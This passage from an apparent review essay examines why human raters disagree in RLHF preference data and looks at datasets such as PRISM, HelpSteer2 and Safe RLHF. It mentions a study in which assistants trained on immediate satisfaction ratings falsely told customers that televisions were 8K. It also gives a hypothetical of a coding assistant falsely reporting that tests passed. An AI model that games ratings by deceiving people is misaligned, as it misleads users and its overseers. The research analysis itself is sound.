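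In the PRISM dataset, some people rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. Of 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, 25 were classified as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers assigned these categories partly by judging whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference, so the results depend on how well they could imagine such reasons. For example, one rater scored an accurate answer about burying a geocache (a container hidden for others to find) 89 on one occasion and 15 on another, which the researchers counted as a non-attitude. A change of belief could also explain those scores, since the rater might have thought the answer was wrong when scoring it 15 and known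 it was right when scoring it 89.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, asks people to rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's output by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to the wording. But someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor may not realise that the requests are equivalent, and may think the second describes ordinary engineering.

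To see how inconsistency affects the overall result, the researchers grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy. They compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied in random sets of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average than the other half's. The paper's abstract describes this gap as the shift caused by removing inconsistent raters, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points if both halves rated the same number of requests.

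Ghafouri and colleagues also report that for 18.6% of requests, removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. They calculated verdicts by repeatedly drawing five raters at a time. In an appendix, they separately report that 17 verdicts changed when they kept only the more consistent raters and 11 when they kept only the less consistent ones. Many of these verdicts were probably close to begin with.

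It is also unclear whether the more consistent raters were better judges. A rater who carefully separates mild questions about privacy from dangerous ones will give scores that vary a lot within the theme, and so will look less consistent than a rater who believes that every question about privacy is dangerous. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

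A stable misconception passes all of these tests. Someone who firmly believes the warning about cracking knuckles will prefer the response with that warning both today and next month, whichever response comes first and however the question is worded. Their answers to related health questions may fit the same belief. The scheme would count this as a genuine preference to train on. Consistency tests miss both a firmly held false belief and a rater's settled reading of a word like "helpful" because both produce consistent answers.

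Removing inconsistent raters can even give a misconception a majority. Suppose that of 100 raters, 30 believe the warning, 20 know it is false, and 50 are unsure and choose the accurate answer 70% of the time. The accurate answer gets 55 of the 100 votes. If the developer removes the 50 unsure raters, the accurate answer gets only 20 of the remaining 50.

### Separating questions of fact from questions of taste

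Another approach is to classify the questions. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a set of 40 million preference pairs and trained reward models on 26 million of them. In the first stage, a language model described each pair, including how objective and how controversial the preference was, and wrote guidelines for judging the pair. Human raters checked these descriptions for the pairs they labelled and followed rules that varied with task type, objectivity and controversy.

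If a pair needed fact-checking, the rater had to use a search engine before judging. For code, the rater had an AI model run the program. These checks address false beliefs directly without requiring raters to agree about taste. The largest resulting reward model, with 8 billion parameters, beat all existing open reward models on seven benchmarks. The paper credits the human labels, the AI labels based on them and the rating rules. The rules cover much more than the split between objective and subjective, so these scores don't show how much the split helped.

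Many pairs are also partly subjective and partly objective. Raters may differ in taste over whether an honest admission is better than a generic summary, but they may also disagree about whether the admission is honest, which is a matter of fact. If the developer labels the whole pair subjective, a disagreement about the model's tools will look like a difference in taste. If the developer labels it objective, raters who know the facts and still disagree will look mistaken. A search engine may not help raters check the facts, since it can't show which tools the model had during that conversation.

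### Giving raters another chance to judge

The most direct way to find out why raters disagree is to give them more information and ask again. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this on a language task in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's anonymized labels and reasons and judged whether each reason made sense.

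For example, according to one text, a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a printed insert. An annotator first decided that this contradicted the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5, but later rejected that label because the text gave only a minimum price. Two of the other three annotators accepted the label.

Annotators stood by 89% of their explanations. But in 188 of the 500 items, there was at least one label that everyone who gave it later stopped supporting, and the researchers counted these labels as errors. Removing explanations their own writers rejected raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Errors therefore accounted for some of the disagreement, but items still had an average of 1.5 labels each after the removal. Agreement rose to 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only labels that most of the other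 annotators accepted, but that filter favours agreement by design.

In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three annotators answered detailed questions about what each of 47 English Reddit comments implied, then reviewed their disagreements. All three initially gave the same answer for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted different answers as agreement when both were true, the figure was at least 72% for every question.

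The annotators called most of the remaining disagreements subjective, usually because they had interpreted the comment differently. Some of these disagreements were about beliefs, because what a commenter meant is a question of fact, even if nobody can settle it. Also, a second look helps only with mistakes that people can recognise without new information.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, supplied missing context to people rating how similar two words were or how toxic an online comment was. They measured each person's uncertainty separately from the disagreement between people. For the tenth of items with the most individual uncertainty, adding context reduced that uncertainty by 21% for words and 26% for comments. When they added context to every item, however, disagreement between people rose by 2% for words and 3.5% for comments. Guidelines from a group discussion reduced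 disagreement on the most disputed items by 22% for words and 11% for comments. Extreme scores often fall on a second measurement anyway, which may explain part of these reductions.

The closest test with chatbots varies whether raters know how the advice turned out. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained shopping assistants that could see the features of three products, while the customer could learn about those features only through the assistant. One group of assistants learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and another from ratings given after the customer had bought something and found out whether it met their needs.

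With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the customers' purchases fell below zero, so they would have been better off buying nothing. One assistant falsely told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options were 8K. With delayed ratings, the purchases improved, and the assistant admitted that none of the televisions was 8K. The customer's needs were the same in both cases, so the ratings changed because of what the customer knew. But a language model played the customers whose ratings trained the assistants. A separate study found that real people also did better with the assistants trained on delayed ratings, but it did not test why human raters disagree with one another.

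No published study seems to have taken pairs of chatbot responses on which human raters disagreed, told the raters a fact they lacked about the model, and asked them again. Such a study would need safeguards, because people may change their answers just to follow a hint. *The LLM Effect* (2024) reports that expert annotators' labels matched a language model's 44% of the time when the experts worked alone and 72% when they saw its suggestions. Researchers should therefore give raters a fact, such as a list of the model's tools, and not a verdict on which response is better.

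Researchers could adapt the attachment experiment suggested earlier by randomly dividing the raters of a disputed pair into three groups. One would judge the pair again with no new information, which would show how often people change their minds anyway. Another would learn whether the model could open attachments, and the third would learn something true but irrelevant. Suppose half the raters originally chose the honest admission. If 85% of the group told about attachments now chose it and the other two groups stayed near 50%, beliefs about the model's tools would explain most of the disagreement.

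If the informed group also stayed split nearly in half, the researchers should first ask its members whether they now thought the model could open the file, since some might not have read or believed the note. They could then explain what "better" meant and ask again. If the answers changed, that would suggest that raters had read the question differently. Raters who understood the question, believed the note and still disagreed in the same way each time would probably differ in values.

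A developer would need to do this only for a sample of disputed pairs, which a distributional reward model could help find. If a note about the model's tools settled most of the disagreements in the sample, the developer could add that note to the comparison screen for every rater.

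## Does asking for separate labels separate values from beliefs?

Giving raters a missing fact and asking them again takes a second round of work. A developer could instead ask more specific questions in the first round and collect a decomposed label, which is a set of separate judgements in place of one overall preference. There are three main ways to split a judgement:

- By attribute: the rater scores the whole response for accuracy, helpfulness or harm.
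- By part: the rater marks the sentences that contain an error.
- By belief: the rater says how likely a claim is to be true, or whether the model could have known it.

To measure raters' beliefs directly, a developer has to ask about them. A rater who thinks that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis will still give full marks for accuracy to a response that falsely warns that it does. But the developer can find that mistake by checking the accuracy score against a reliable source. If the rater had given only an overall preference, the developer couldn't have told the mistake from a matter of taste.

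The systems below train or judge language models, so this evidence is more direct than the evidence from simulated driving and grids. But it mostly concerns beliefs about facts and includes little on beliefs about what a model can do.

### Scores for each attribute

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets split ratings by attribute. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 people scored responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three of about 1,000 people score each response from 0 to 4. They kept the three sets of scores that agreed most and excluded about half of all annotations. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. This filter would keep a misconception that raters share, and it might remove the scores of an informed minority.

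The resulting reward model predicts all five scores. To train a policy, the team combined three of them:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

Suppose response A gets 4 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness, response B gets 2 and 4, and both get 4 for coherence. B has the higher weighted total, 6.3 to 6.0. If the weights on helpfulness and correctness are swapped, A wins by the same margin. The raters' scores haven't changed, so the result depends on a value judgement about how much accuracy matters compared with helpfulness. Wang and colleagues chose the weights that best separated preferred from rejected responses in a benchmark called RewardBench, so in effect they adopted the priorities behind that benchmark.

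A large weight on correctness did not guarantee a more truthful policy. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the starting model scored 60.3%. Reinforcement learning with the goodness formula lowered this to 56.3%, while training directly on pairs ranked by helpfulness alone raised it to 63.2%. The team suspects the score fell because the reinforcement learning prompts included too few multiple-choice questions, the format of the test.

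### Separate models for help and harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, split the judgement into two labels and trained a model on each. Crowdworkers checked every response against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm labels trained a cost model, which gives harmful responses a score above zero. The policy then learned to maximise

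reward − λ × cost.

The multiplier λ rises when the policy's average cost is over a set limit and falls when it is under. Suppose a slightly risky answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, while a refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1.5. The answer scores higher when λ is below 1, and the refusal scores higher when λ is above 1. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed multipliers from 0.01 to 100. With the extreme values, the policy did well on one goal but poorly on the other, and even the moderate values worked less well than letting λ adjust. The developer still has to choose the cost limit, which reflects how much harm they will accept.

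Three rounds of training, starting from the now very old Alpaca-7B, reduced the share of harmful responses on the team's test prompts from 53.1% to 2.5%. Splitting the labels seems to have helped. Crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, but on only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. A policy the team trained on overall preferences between the same responses became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with separate labels. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also reports better results from separate labels than from single ones.

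These labels separate two values that often conflict, so raters no longer have to weigh one against the other. But each label still mixes a rater's values with their beliefs. A rater who doesn't know that bleach and ammonia give off toxic gas when mixed will label a cleaning tip that combines them as harmless, and the cost model will learn that error from the label.

The limit also applies only to the average. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero, even though the last is very harmful. Dai and colleagues wanted a limit on every response but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that nothing guarantees the trained model will stay within even the average limit. Its method guarantees this with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via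 Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another variant that constrains the whole distribution of costs. All these limits apply to the cost model's scores, so they can't prevent a harm that the raters failed to recognise.

### Marking the part that is wrong

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to mark errors in long answers to factual questions. Workers marked phrases that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and facts that were wrong or impossible to verify. They also noted whether the whole answer left anything out. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of these three kinds of error.

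The workers judged the facts against passages of text containing the relevant information, which makes their own beliefs matter much less. Someone who grew up hearing the warning about knuckles would see that the passage contradicted it. This works only if the developer has relevant, correct passages.

Marking errors in one answer took about six minutes and cost $1.65, the same as comparing four answers to the same question. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained on these error labels in 30.5% of cases and the policy trained on overall preferences in 24.5%, and the other 45% were ties. The advantage is small, but it came from labels collected without asking which answer was better overall.

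The team then varied the weight on relevance while keeping the weights on facts and completeness fixed. The percentages below come from the reward models' own judgements of the text.

| Weight on relevance | Phrases judged relevant and coherent | Sentences judged free of factual errors | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 110 |

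A developer who cares less about brevity therefore gets a model that makes fewer factual errors, even though the labels for facts are the same. Wu and colleagues think this happens because a heavy penalty for irrelevance makes the policy draw less on the passages.

The instructions contained another value judgement. Workers checked facts only in text they had not already marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, so a false claim in an irrelevant aside was never labelled false.

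### Rubrics

Rubrics also split a judgement into parts, usually for an AI judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics that score each quality from rubrics that reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. It also describes fact-checking rubrics, which compare a response with an outside source.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write between 7 and 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt, using a reference answer as a guide. In one version of the method, the reward is

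reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

The team set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Suppose a rubric for the knuckle question makes it essential to report no link with arthritis, important to say when to see a doctor, and optional to sound friendly. An answer that meets only the essential criterion scores 1.0 out of 2.0, the same as a friendly answer that repeats the myth and says when to see a doctor.

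In another version, an AI judge reads the criteria and their labels, then gives a single score. This version worked best overall, but the judge decides how to weight the criteria, so it is harder to tell how much a factual error lowered the score.

Rubrics also change whose beliefs matter. If the person writing the criteria believes the myth that cracking your knuckles harms your joints, the rubric may require a warning about joint damage, and the judge will then mark down every accurate answer. But anyone who knows the facts can read the criterion and correct it once, while the same mistake is harder to find among thousands of preference labels.

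Gunjal and colleagues tested the method on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians:

| What the AI judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
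| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

The reference answer and the model's unaided rubric helped about equally, and combining them helped more. The combination therefore seems to provide both better facts and a better way of applying them. GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly.

### How an overall impression affects every score

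Separate scores are useful only if raters judge each attribute separately, and psychologists have known since the 1920s that raters often don't. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) defines the halo effect as the influence of an overall evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes. A rater who likes a response may score it as accurate without checking, in which case the accuracy label only repeats the rater's overall preference.

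In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943, up from 0.853 in the original dataset, so either score accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other. Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.50 with coherence and 0.06 with verbosity. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to newer models nearly always writing coherently, which makes the facts matter more to how helpful a response is. The guidelines probably contributed too, because they define correctness to include completeness and doing what the user asked, which are also much of what makes a response helpful.

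A rough calculation suggests that the raters' mistakes in the two scores were also correlated. Agreement between two raters was about 0.79 for each attribute. Averaging three raters would raise the reliability of each score to about 0.92, and if mistakes in the two scores were unrelated, the correlation between the scores should not exceed that. The calculation can't show which score influenced the other. A rater who mistakes a falsehood for a fact will reasonably find the response more helpful, but raters may also assume that a response is correct because they like it.

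The study by Hosking and colleagues provides better evidence that an overall impression affects judgements of fact. Crowdworkers marked responses to the wrong request as less factual, although their instructions told them to judge each kind of error separately, to assess facts regardless of what the request said, and to look things up on Google or Wikipedia. They also wrongly marked these responses as more self-contradictory.

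Crowdworkers missed many of the factual errors that the researchers found. They marked factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary responses, while the researchers marked them in 20.3%. The pay helps to explain the difference, because it suggests that crowdworkers had little time to look things up. They received £0.60 for checking two responses for several kinds of error, and median earnings across the experiments were over £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical pair took less than three minutes.

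Checking for specific errors also affects overall scores. People who had just checked for them gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't. A developer who asks about accuracy first may therefore get an overall preference that depends more on accuracy.

AI judges can have a much stronger halo effect than people. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.98 between GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores, compared with 0.32 for human scores. GPT-4 gave the scores in a single output, and its earlier scores influenced the later ones. Asking about each attribute separately should reduce that influence but requires more prompts.

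Irrelevant information can also affect an AI judge's scores. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had an LLM assess business models, and found that adding a line naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk as a backer of one of them changed the results by 12 to 13 percentage points. Some biases are easier to correct because they are consistent. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), AI judges' average scores ranged from 0.14 below human scores to 0.82 above them on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the attribute. A developer with enough human scores can subtract a steady difference like this. Subtraction doesn't correct a halo effect, because the size of the error changes with each response.

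A high correlation between scores doesn't alone prove a halo effect, since good responses may be good in several ways. Developers could test for one by making a single fact in a response false without changing the style, then changing the style but not the facts. If raters judge the two separately, the first change should lower only the accuracy score and the second should change only the style score.

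### Asking what the rater believes

HelpSteer2's guidelines include a small example of asking about belief. Next to the correctness score, raters could say whether they were very confident, somewhat confident or unsure, with instructions to choose "unsure" when they couldn't verify key information. The reward model learned only the five attribute scores, but a developer could also use the confidence ratings, for instance by sending responses that raters were unsure about to an expert. This would not catch misconceptions that raters hold confidently.

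A probability is more informative. If a rater says a claim is 90% likely to be true, the developer can compare this estimate with how often such claims are true. The developer can also combine it with the rater's choice to estimate how much the rater minds mistakes, as in Ana's case. But the halo effect may influence the probability too, since a fluent answer can raise it.

The developer usually knows more than the rater about what the model could have done, so telling raters may be better than asking them. HelpSteer2's guidelines tell raters that the model cannot use files whose content is missing from the task, which would answer whether the chatbot in the earlier example could have opened the attachment. They also warn that the model may lack internet access, and instruct raters to score a response that declines for that reason above one that makes up facts. Asking raters what they think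 the model could do is still a useful check on whether they have read and believed the guidelines.

Developers can also ask counterfactual questions about what a rater would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) discusses this idea and cites Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) for it. Suppose a rater chose the coding assistant's report that all the tests passed over the report that the test runner crashed. The developer then asks which report the rater would prefer if the tests had never run. If the rater switches, the first choice relied on a belief about the tests. If the rater doesn't switch, they may care only about the code, or they may not mind a false report.

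This has an advantage over telling raters the truth and asking again, because the developer doesn't need to know the truth yet. The developer can collect both answers now, then check the log and use the one that applies. But the developer must guess which belief matters, and asking about every combination of five beliefs would take 32 questions. Raters may also predict their own reactions badly, or say they would prefer honesty because it sounds better.

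Kazeev and Phan think the method improves on ordinary feedback, but only partly. They object that people's existing beliefs can still affect their answers, and that the method still treats accuracy as a matter of preference when it should depend on what is true. No published study seems to have tested counterfactual questions on preference labels, so it is unclear how serious these problems are.

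### Should raters' approval decide the facts?

Coyne recommends splitting the rating task, which would change what the form asks, who the raters are, and how the developer combines their answers.

| Question | Who should judge | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | People with relevant knowledge | A single verdict, such as the majority's |
| Is this phrase offensive? | People who represent or understand the community | The share who find it offensive |
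| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | People who can predict the designers' choice | A single verdict |
| Should the model say who won a disputed election? | A random or representative group of the public | Majority rule as a starting point |

HelpSteer2 removed pairs on which raters disagreed strongly about helpfulness. According to Coyne, filtering out disagreement makes sense for a question about a medication dose, but not for one about what a community finds offensive, because there the disagreement is part of the answer.

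Using separate procedures doesn't determine how much weight each answer should get. Coyne notes that any single reward already includes such a weighting, and suggests asking whose judgement should set it. HelpSteer2's weight of 0.8 on correctness could come from the designers, from evidence about what users want, or from a group that represents the public.

Kazeev and Phan argue that people's preferences should never outweigh the facts. Developers would train a model to be competent within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let people's preferences decide matters such as style and the many legitimate trade-offs within those limits. They would measure accuracy with forecasting scores and calibration tests rather than raters' approval. One of Kazeev and Phan's reasons is that false beliefs about public facts are systematic. For example, the typical person in a rich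 country underestimates how many of the world's children have been vaccinated, so raters might mark down the correct figure.

A fixed limit would break the tie in the knuckle rubric, because the friendly answer that repeats the myth would fail whatever else it did well. The limit would also apply to lies that help people. Kazeev and Phan point out that exaggerating how well a treatment works may lead patients to follow it more carefully, so a model rewarded only for good outcomes could learn to exaggerate.

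This proposal protects accuracy better than a large weight does, but only where someone can measure accuracy. Forecasting scores need events with known outcomes, and most of what a chatbot says is not a forecast. A model can also avoid every false claim by refusing to answer. Kazeev and Phan treat refusal as a last resort for cases where no useful answer satisfies the limits, so training has to reward competence strongly enough to prevent needless refusals.

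A broader objection to both proposals is that many judgements mix facts and values. To decide whether a home remedy is harmful, a rater has to estimate how often it injures people and decide how much risk is acceptable. Even HelpSteer2's correctness score has this problem, because full marks require all necessary details, and which details are necessary depends on the user's purpose. Kazeev and Phan accept part of the objection, noting that one could judge advice about education by its effect on earnings, independence or civic life, and that choosing between these is a question of values.

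Often the developer can split the question again. Medical experts could estimate how often the remedy causes injuries, and a representative group could then decide whether a chatbot should recommend something with that level of risk. Splitting is harder for a question such as whether a response is manipulative. The answer depends partly on how the response affects readers and partly on which kinds of influence are fair, and a rater may not be able to judge one without the other.

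### How much does help with the facts cost?

The easiest precaution is to avoid asking raters about things they can't judge. Wang and colleagues removed prompts containing code because their raters weren't programmers. This prevents some mistakes, but it leaves the reward model without human guidance on those topics.

Telling raters to look things up is also cheap, but Hosking's results suggest that it achieves little if the pay encourages people to finish in three minutes. Wu's workers had twice as long for a single question and were given passages, so they didn't have to search. The two studies used different tasks and measured accuracy differently, so comparing them can't show how much the passages helped. Still, it seems sensible to give raters the evidence and pay them for the time it takes to read it.

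In Gunjal's experiment, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did at least as well as rubrics that physicians wrote. Medical experts' time is expensive, and it may be better spent writing or checking one good answer, which a model can then turn into a list of criteria. The difference was only 1.1 points, and the result comes from a single benchmark, so other subjects may need more expert involvement.

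An AI model can also suggest a label or point out errors, which costs little per response. But *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 people, found that suggested labels saved no time, made people more confident, and moved their labels towards the AI's. When the researchers used these labels to test AI models, the models' scores on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the AI had influenced the answers it was being tested against.

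The tasks in that experiment were subjective, so people had no facts to check the suggestions against. A critique that quotes a source or points to a line in the log may work better, because the rater can verify it. To find out, a developer could record the rater's accuracy score before and after showing the critique, and experts could check a sample of the responses whose scores changed. If the changes usually brought the scores closer to the experts' judgements, the critiques would be correcting raters' beliefs. If raters changed their scores just as readily after a mistaken critique, they would only be adopting the AI's beliefs.

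## Should raters make allowance for what the model can do?

A rater can know exactly how good a model is and still not know what to do with that knowledge. Suppose a rater compares two clips of a self-driving car. In one, the car takes a short road along a cliff edge and arrives early. In the other, it takes a longer road inland. The car stayed on the road in the first clip, but the rater knows that it goes over the cliff on one in ten trips along the short road. Should the rater still prefer the short road?

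Some researchers tell raters to judge the output alone and leave the model's abilities to training. Others treat the label as an instruction to the model, so the best label depends on what the model can carry out. For example, a short but risky road may suit a flawless driver and endanger a clumsy one. Most of the evidence on this question comes from mathematics and small simulated worlds, so the discussion of language models below relies largely on argument.

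### Judging the clip or teaching the driver

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early study with simulated robots and Atari games, had raters judge the output alone. Raters had to pick the clip in which better things happened, and their instructions said, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For the Atari games, they also had to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, such as whether it had more lives left.

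This approach works well if the car can practise afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that arriving early is worth 10, arriving later is worth 6 and going over the cliff is worth −100. A car that falls on 10% of its trips averages −1 on the short road. During reinforcement learning it tries both roads many times, gets more reward on the long one and learns to take it. A rater's preference for the successful short trip does no harm, as long as raters also marked down the clips in which the car fell.

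Practice runs already count the model's failures, so if the rater also makes allowance for them, they count twice. Suppose a better car falls on 2% of its trips, which makes the short road worth 7.8 on average. A rater whose belief about the car is perfectly accurate might give a successful short trip 7.8 instead of 10. In practice runs, the short road then averages 0.98 × 7.8 − 0.02 × 100, or about 5.6, so the car learns to take the long road, although the short one is better for it.

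The case for making allowance is much stronger with training methods that give the car no practice. Contrastive preference learning, like direct preference optimization for language models, adjusts the policy to fit the raters' choices without a separate reinforcement learning step. If raters prefer the short road, the car learns to take it at the junction, and nothing later in training corrects this.

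Raters may make allowance whatever the developer intends. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that annotators often change their labels when they believe a system will learn from them. An experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* shows how large the change can be. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing green squares, and scored each step from −50 to 50. In the last round, every dog took the same mediocre route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. On average, participants scored the first step of this route 9.8 if their dog had previously walked straight through the green squares, −18.3 if it had taken the mediocre route all along, and −10.8 if it had previously taken the best route.

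The paper defends praising a partial improvement as good teaching, since the praise shows the learner which way to go. But the algorithm has to treat the praise as meaning "better than before". If it treats the praise as meaning "good", it may settle on the mediocre route.

### What should the rater expect?

Dandekar and colleagues give the most developed argument for making allowance. In their belief-based preference model, a rater imagines how the agent will behave and scores each move by its advantage over that behaviour:

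advantage of a move = value of making the move and then behaving as the rater expects − value of behaving as the rater expects from the start.

The rater adds up the advantages in each clip. The Bradley-Terry formula then multiplies the difference between the two totals by a constant α and converts the result into the probability of each choice. The larger α is, the more consistently the rater picks the clip with the higher total. The regret model is the special case in which the rater expects perfect behaviour.

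Suppose each clip stops just after the car turns onto one of the roads, and α is 1. A rater who expects flawless driving values the short road at 10 and the long one at 6, and picks the short one 98% of the time. A rater who expects a fall on 10% of trips values the short road at −1 and picks it less than once in a thousand comparisons.

This only works if the clips stop before the destination. If each move has a predictable result, the advantages in a clip add up to the reward it contains, plus the value the rater expects from the place where it stops, minus a constant. When both clips reach the destination, the rater expects no further value, so the short road scores higher whatever the rater thinks of the driver. To capture the worry that the car couldn't repeat the trip, a modeller has to treat the car's slips as part of the world, like ice on the road, rather than as moves it chose.

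Dandekar and colleagues define an ideal belief about what the agent can do. Given a fixed set of clip pairs, each way of labelling them would produce some trained policy, and a belief is ideal if it leads a rater to give the labels that produce the policy with the highest reward. With unlimited, error-free labels and an agent that can learn any behaviour, expecting perfection is ideal. Otherwise, the ideal expectation may be lower.

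Nobody can check this belief against a known answer. Fifteen pairs, each with two possible labels, can be labeled in 32,768 ways, and a developer would have to train a policy on each set of labels to find the best one. The paper acknowledges that the ideal may require an oracle's knowledge.

### How much can a wrong expectation cost?

The paper's main theorem limits the damage. Let δ be the disagreement, meaning the gap between the value that the rater gives a move and the value that the nearest ideal belief gives it. Let γ be the discount factor, which makes a reward one step later count γ times as much. Then

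return lost ≤ δ / (1 − γ).

If δ is 2 and γ is 0.9, the trained policy earns at most 20 less than the best one available. The proof has four steps:

1. Raters compare single moves without error, and the trained policy obeys every label. In each position it therefore makes the move that the raters believe is best.
2. Suppose a rater overrates one move in one position by δ. The policy switches to that move only if δ is larger than the gap the ideal belief puts between it and the best move.
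3. A standard result, the performance difference lemma, gives the loss from the switch. It is the share of time the agent spends in that position, times how much worse the move really is, divided by 1 − γ.
4. The move is worse by at most δ, and the share of time is at most 1, so the loss is at most δ / (1 − γ).

The last step doesn't follow from the definitions. Step 2 shows that the move is worse by at most δ according to the ideal belief, but step 4 requires the move to be worse by at most δ given how the best trained policy actually behaves. These bounds are the same only if the ideal belief contains that policy's true values, and the definition requires only that the ideal belief produce the right labels.

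One of the paper's examples shows the gap. An agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a risky one after which it either wins or loses. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing −1, raters label only the first choice, and the trained agent always loses after the risky action. The best available policy is then to play safe. A rater who puts the chance of losing anywhere above 50% will prefer the safe action, so a belief of 51% counts as ideal. A rater who puts the chance at 49% values the risky action at 0.02 instead of −0.02, a disagreement of at most 0.04. With a discount factor of 0.7, the theorem bounds the loss at about 0.13. But this rater prefers the risky action, so the agent takes it and loses, and the real loss is 1.

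The theorem is easily repaired by having δ measure the distance from the best trained policy's true values. This rater's disagreement is then 1.02, the limit rises to 3.4, and the proof works. The repaired theorem also gives more useful advice, because it implies that raters should aim for accurate beliefs about the trained agent. Under the original definition, a badly inaccurate belief can be ideal by luck.

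Even then the theorem doesn't cover the clumsy driver. It assumes a policy that follows every label perfectly, so the agent can fall short only where the labels gave it no guidance. An appendix allows for inconsistent raters, and another result there weights each disagreement by the time the agent spends in that position. A false belief about a junction the car rarely reaches therefore does little harm.

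### The clumsy driver in a grid

Dandekar and colleagues used a simulation to study agents that slip, meaning that they sometimes move at random. The agent starts in one corner of a 7-by-7 grid. The goal, worth 200, is at the other end of the same edge, and two cliff squares worth −200 lie between them. Simulated raters assumed a certain amount of this randomness, expected the best behaviour possible with it, and labelled accordingly. The researchers then trained the agent on the labels with contrastive preference learning. The table shows the agent's average return.

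| Noise the rater assumed | True noise 0 | True noise 0.1 | True noise 0.3 | True noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The accurate belief gave the highest return in three of the four columns. The exception is a true noise of 0.1, where the return was 3.11 when raters assumed a perfect agent and 1.47 when their belief was accurate. The paper doesn't explain this result. Assuming a noise of 0.1 did worse than assuming none in every column, so a mismatch between assumed and true noise can't fully explain the results. The learning method may be part of the cause, because it was derived from the regret model and is therefore suited to labels from raters who compare each move with perfect behaviour.

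The gains from making allowance are also small. Compared with assuming perfection, an accurate belief raised the return by 0.37 at a noise of 0.3, where the two 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, and by 1.09 at a noise of 0.5. Doubting a flawless agent lowered the return by more than 4 points. A rater who had no idea which of the four noise levels applied would have done best to assume perfection, which gave an average return of −0.4 across the four. The next best assumption averaged −2.1. A deadlier cliff or a less valuable goal might reverse this, but these results are weak support for telling raters to make allowance when they are unsure how much to make.

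### A bold answer or a hedge?

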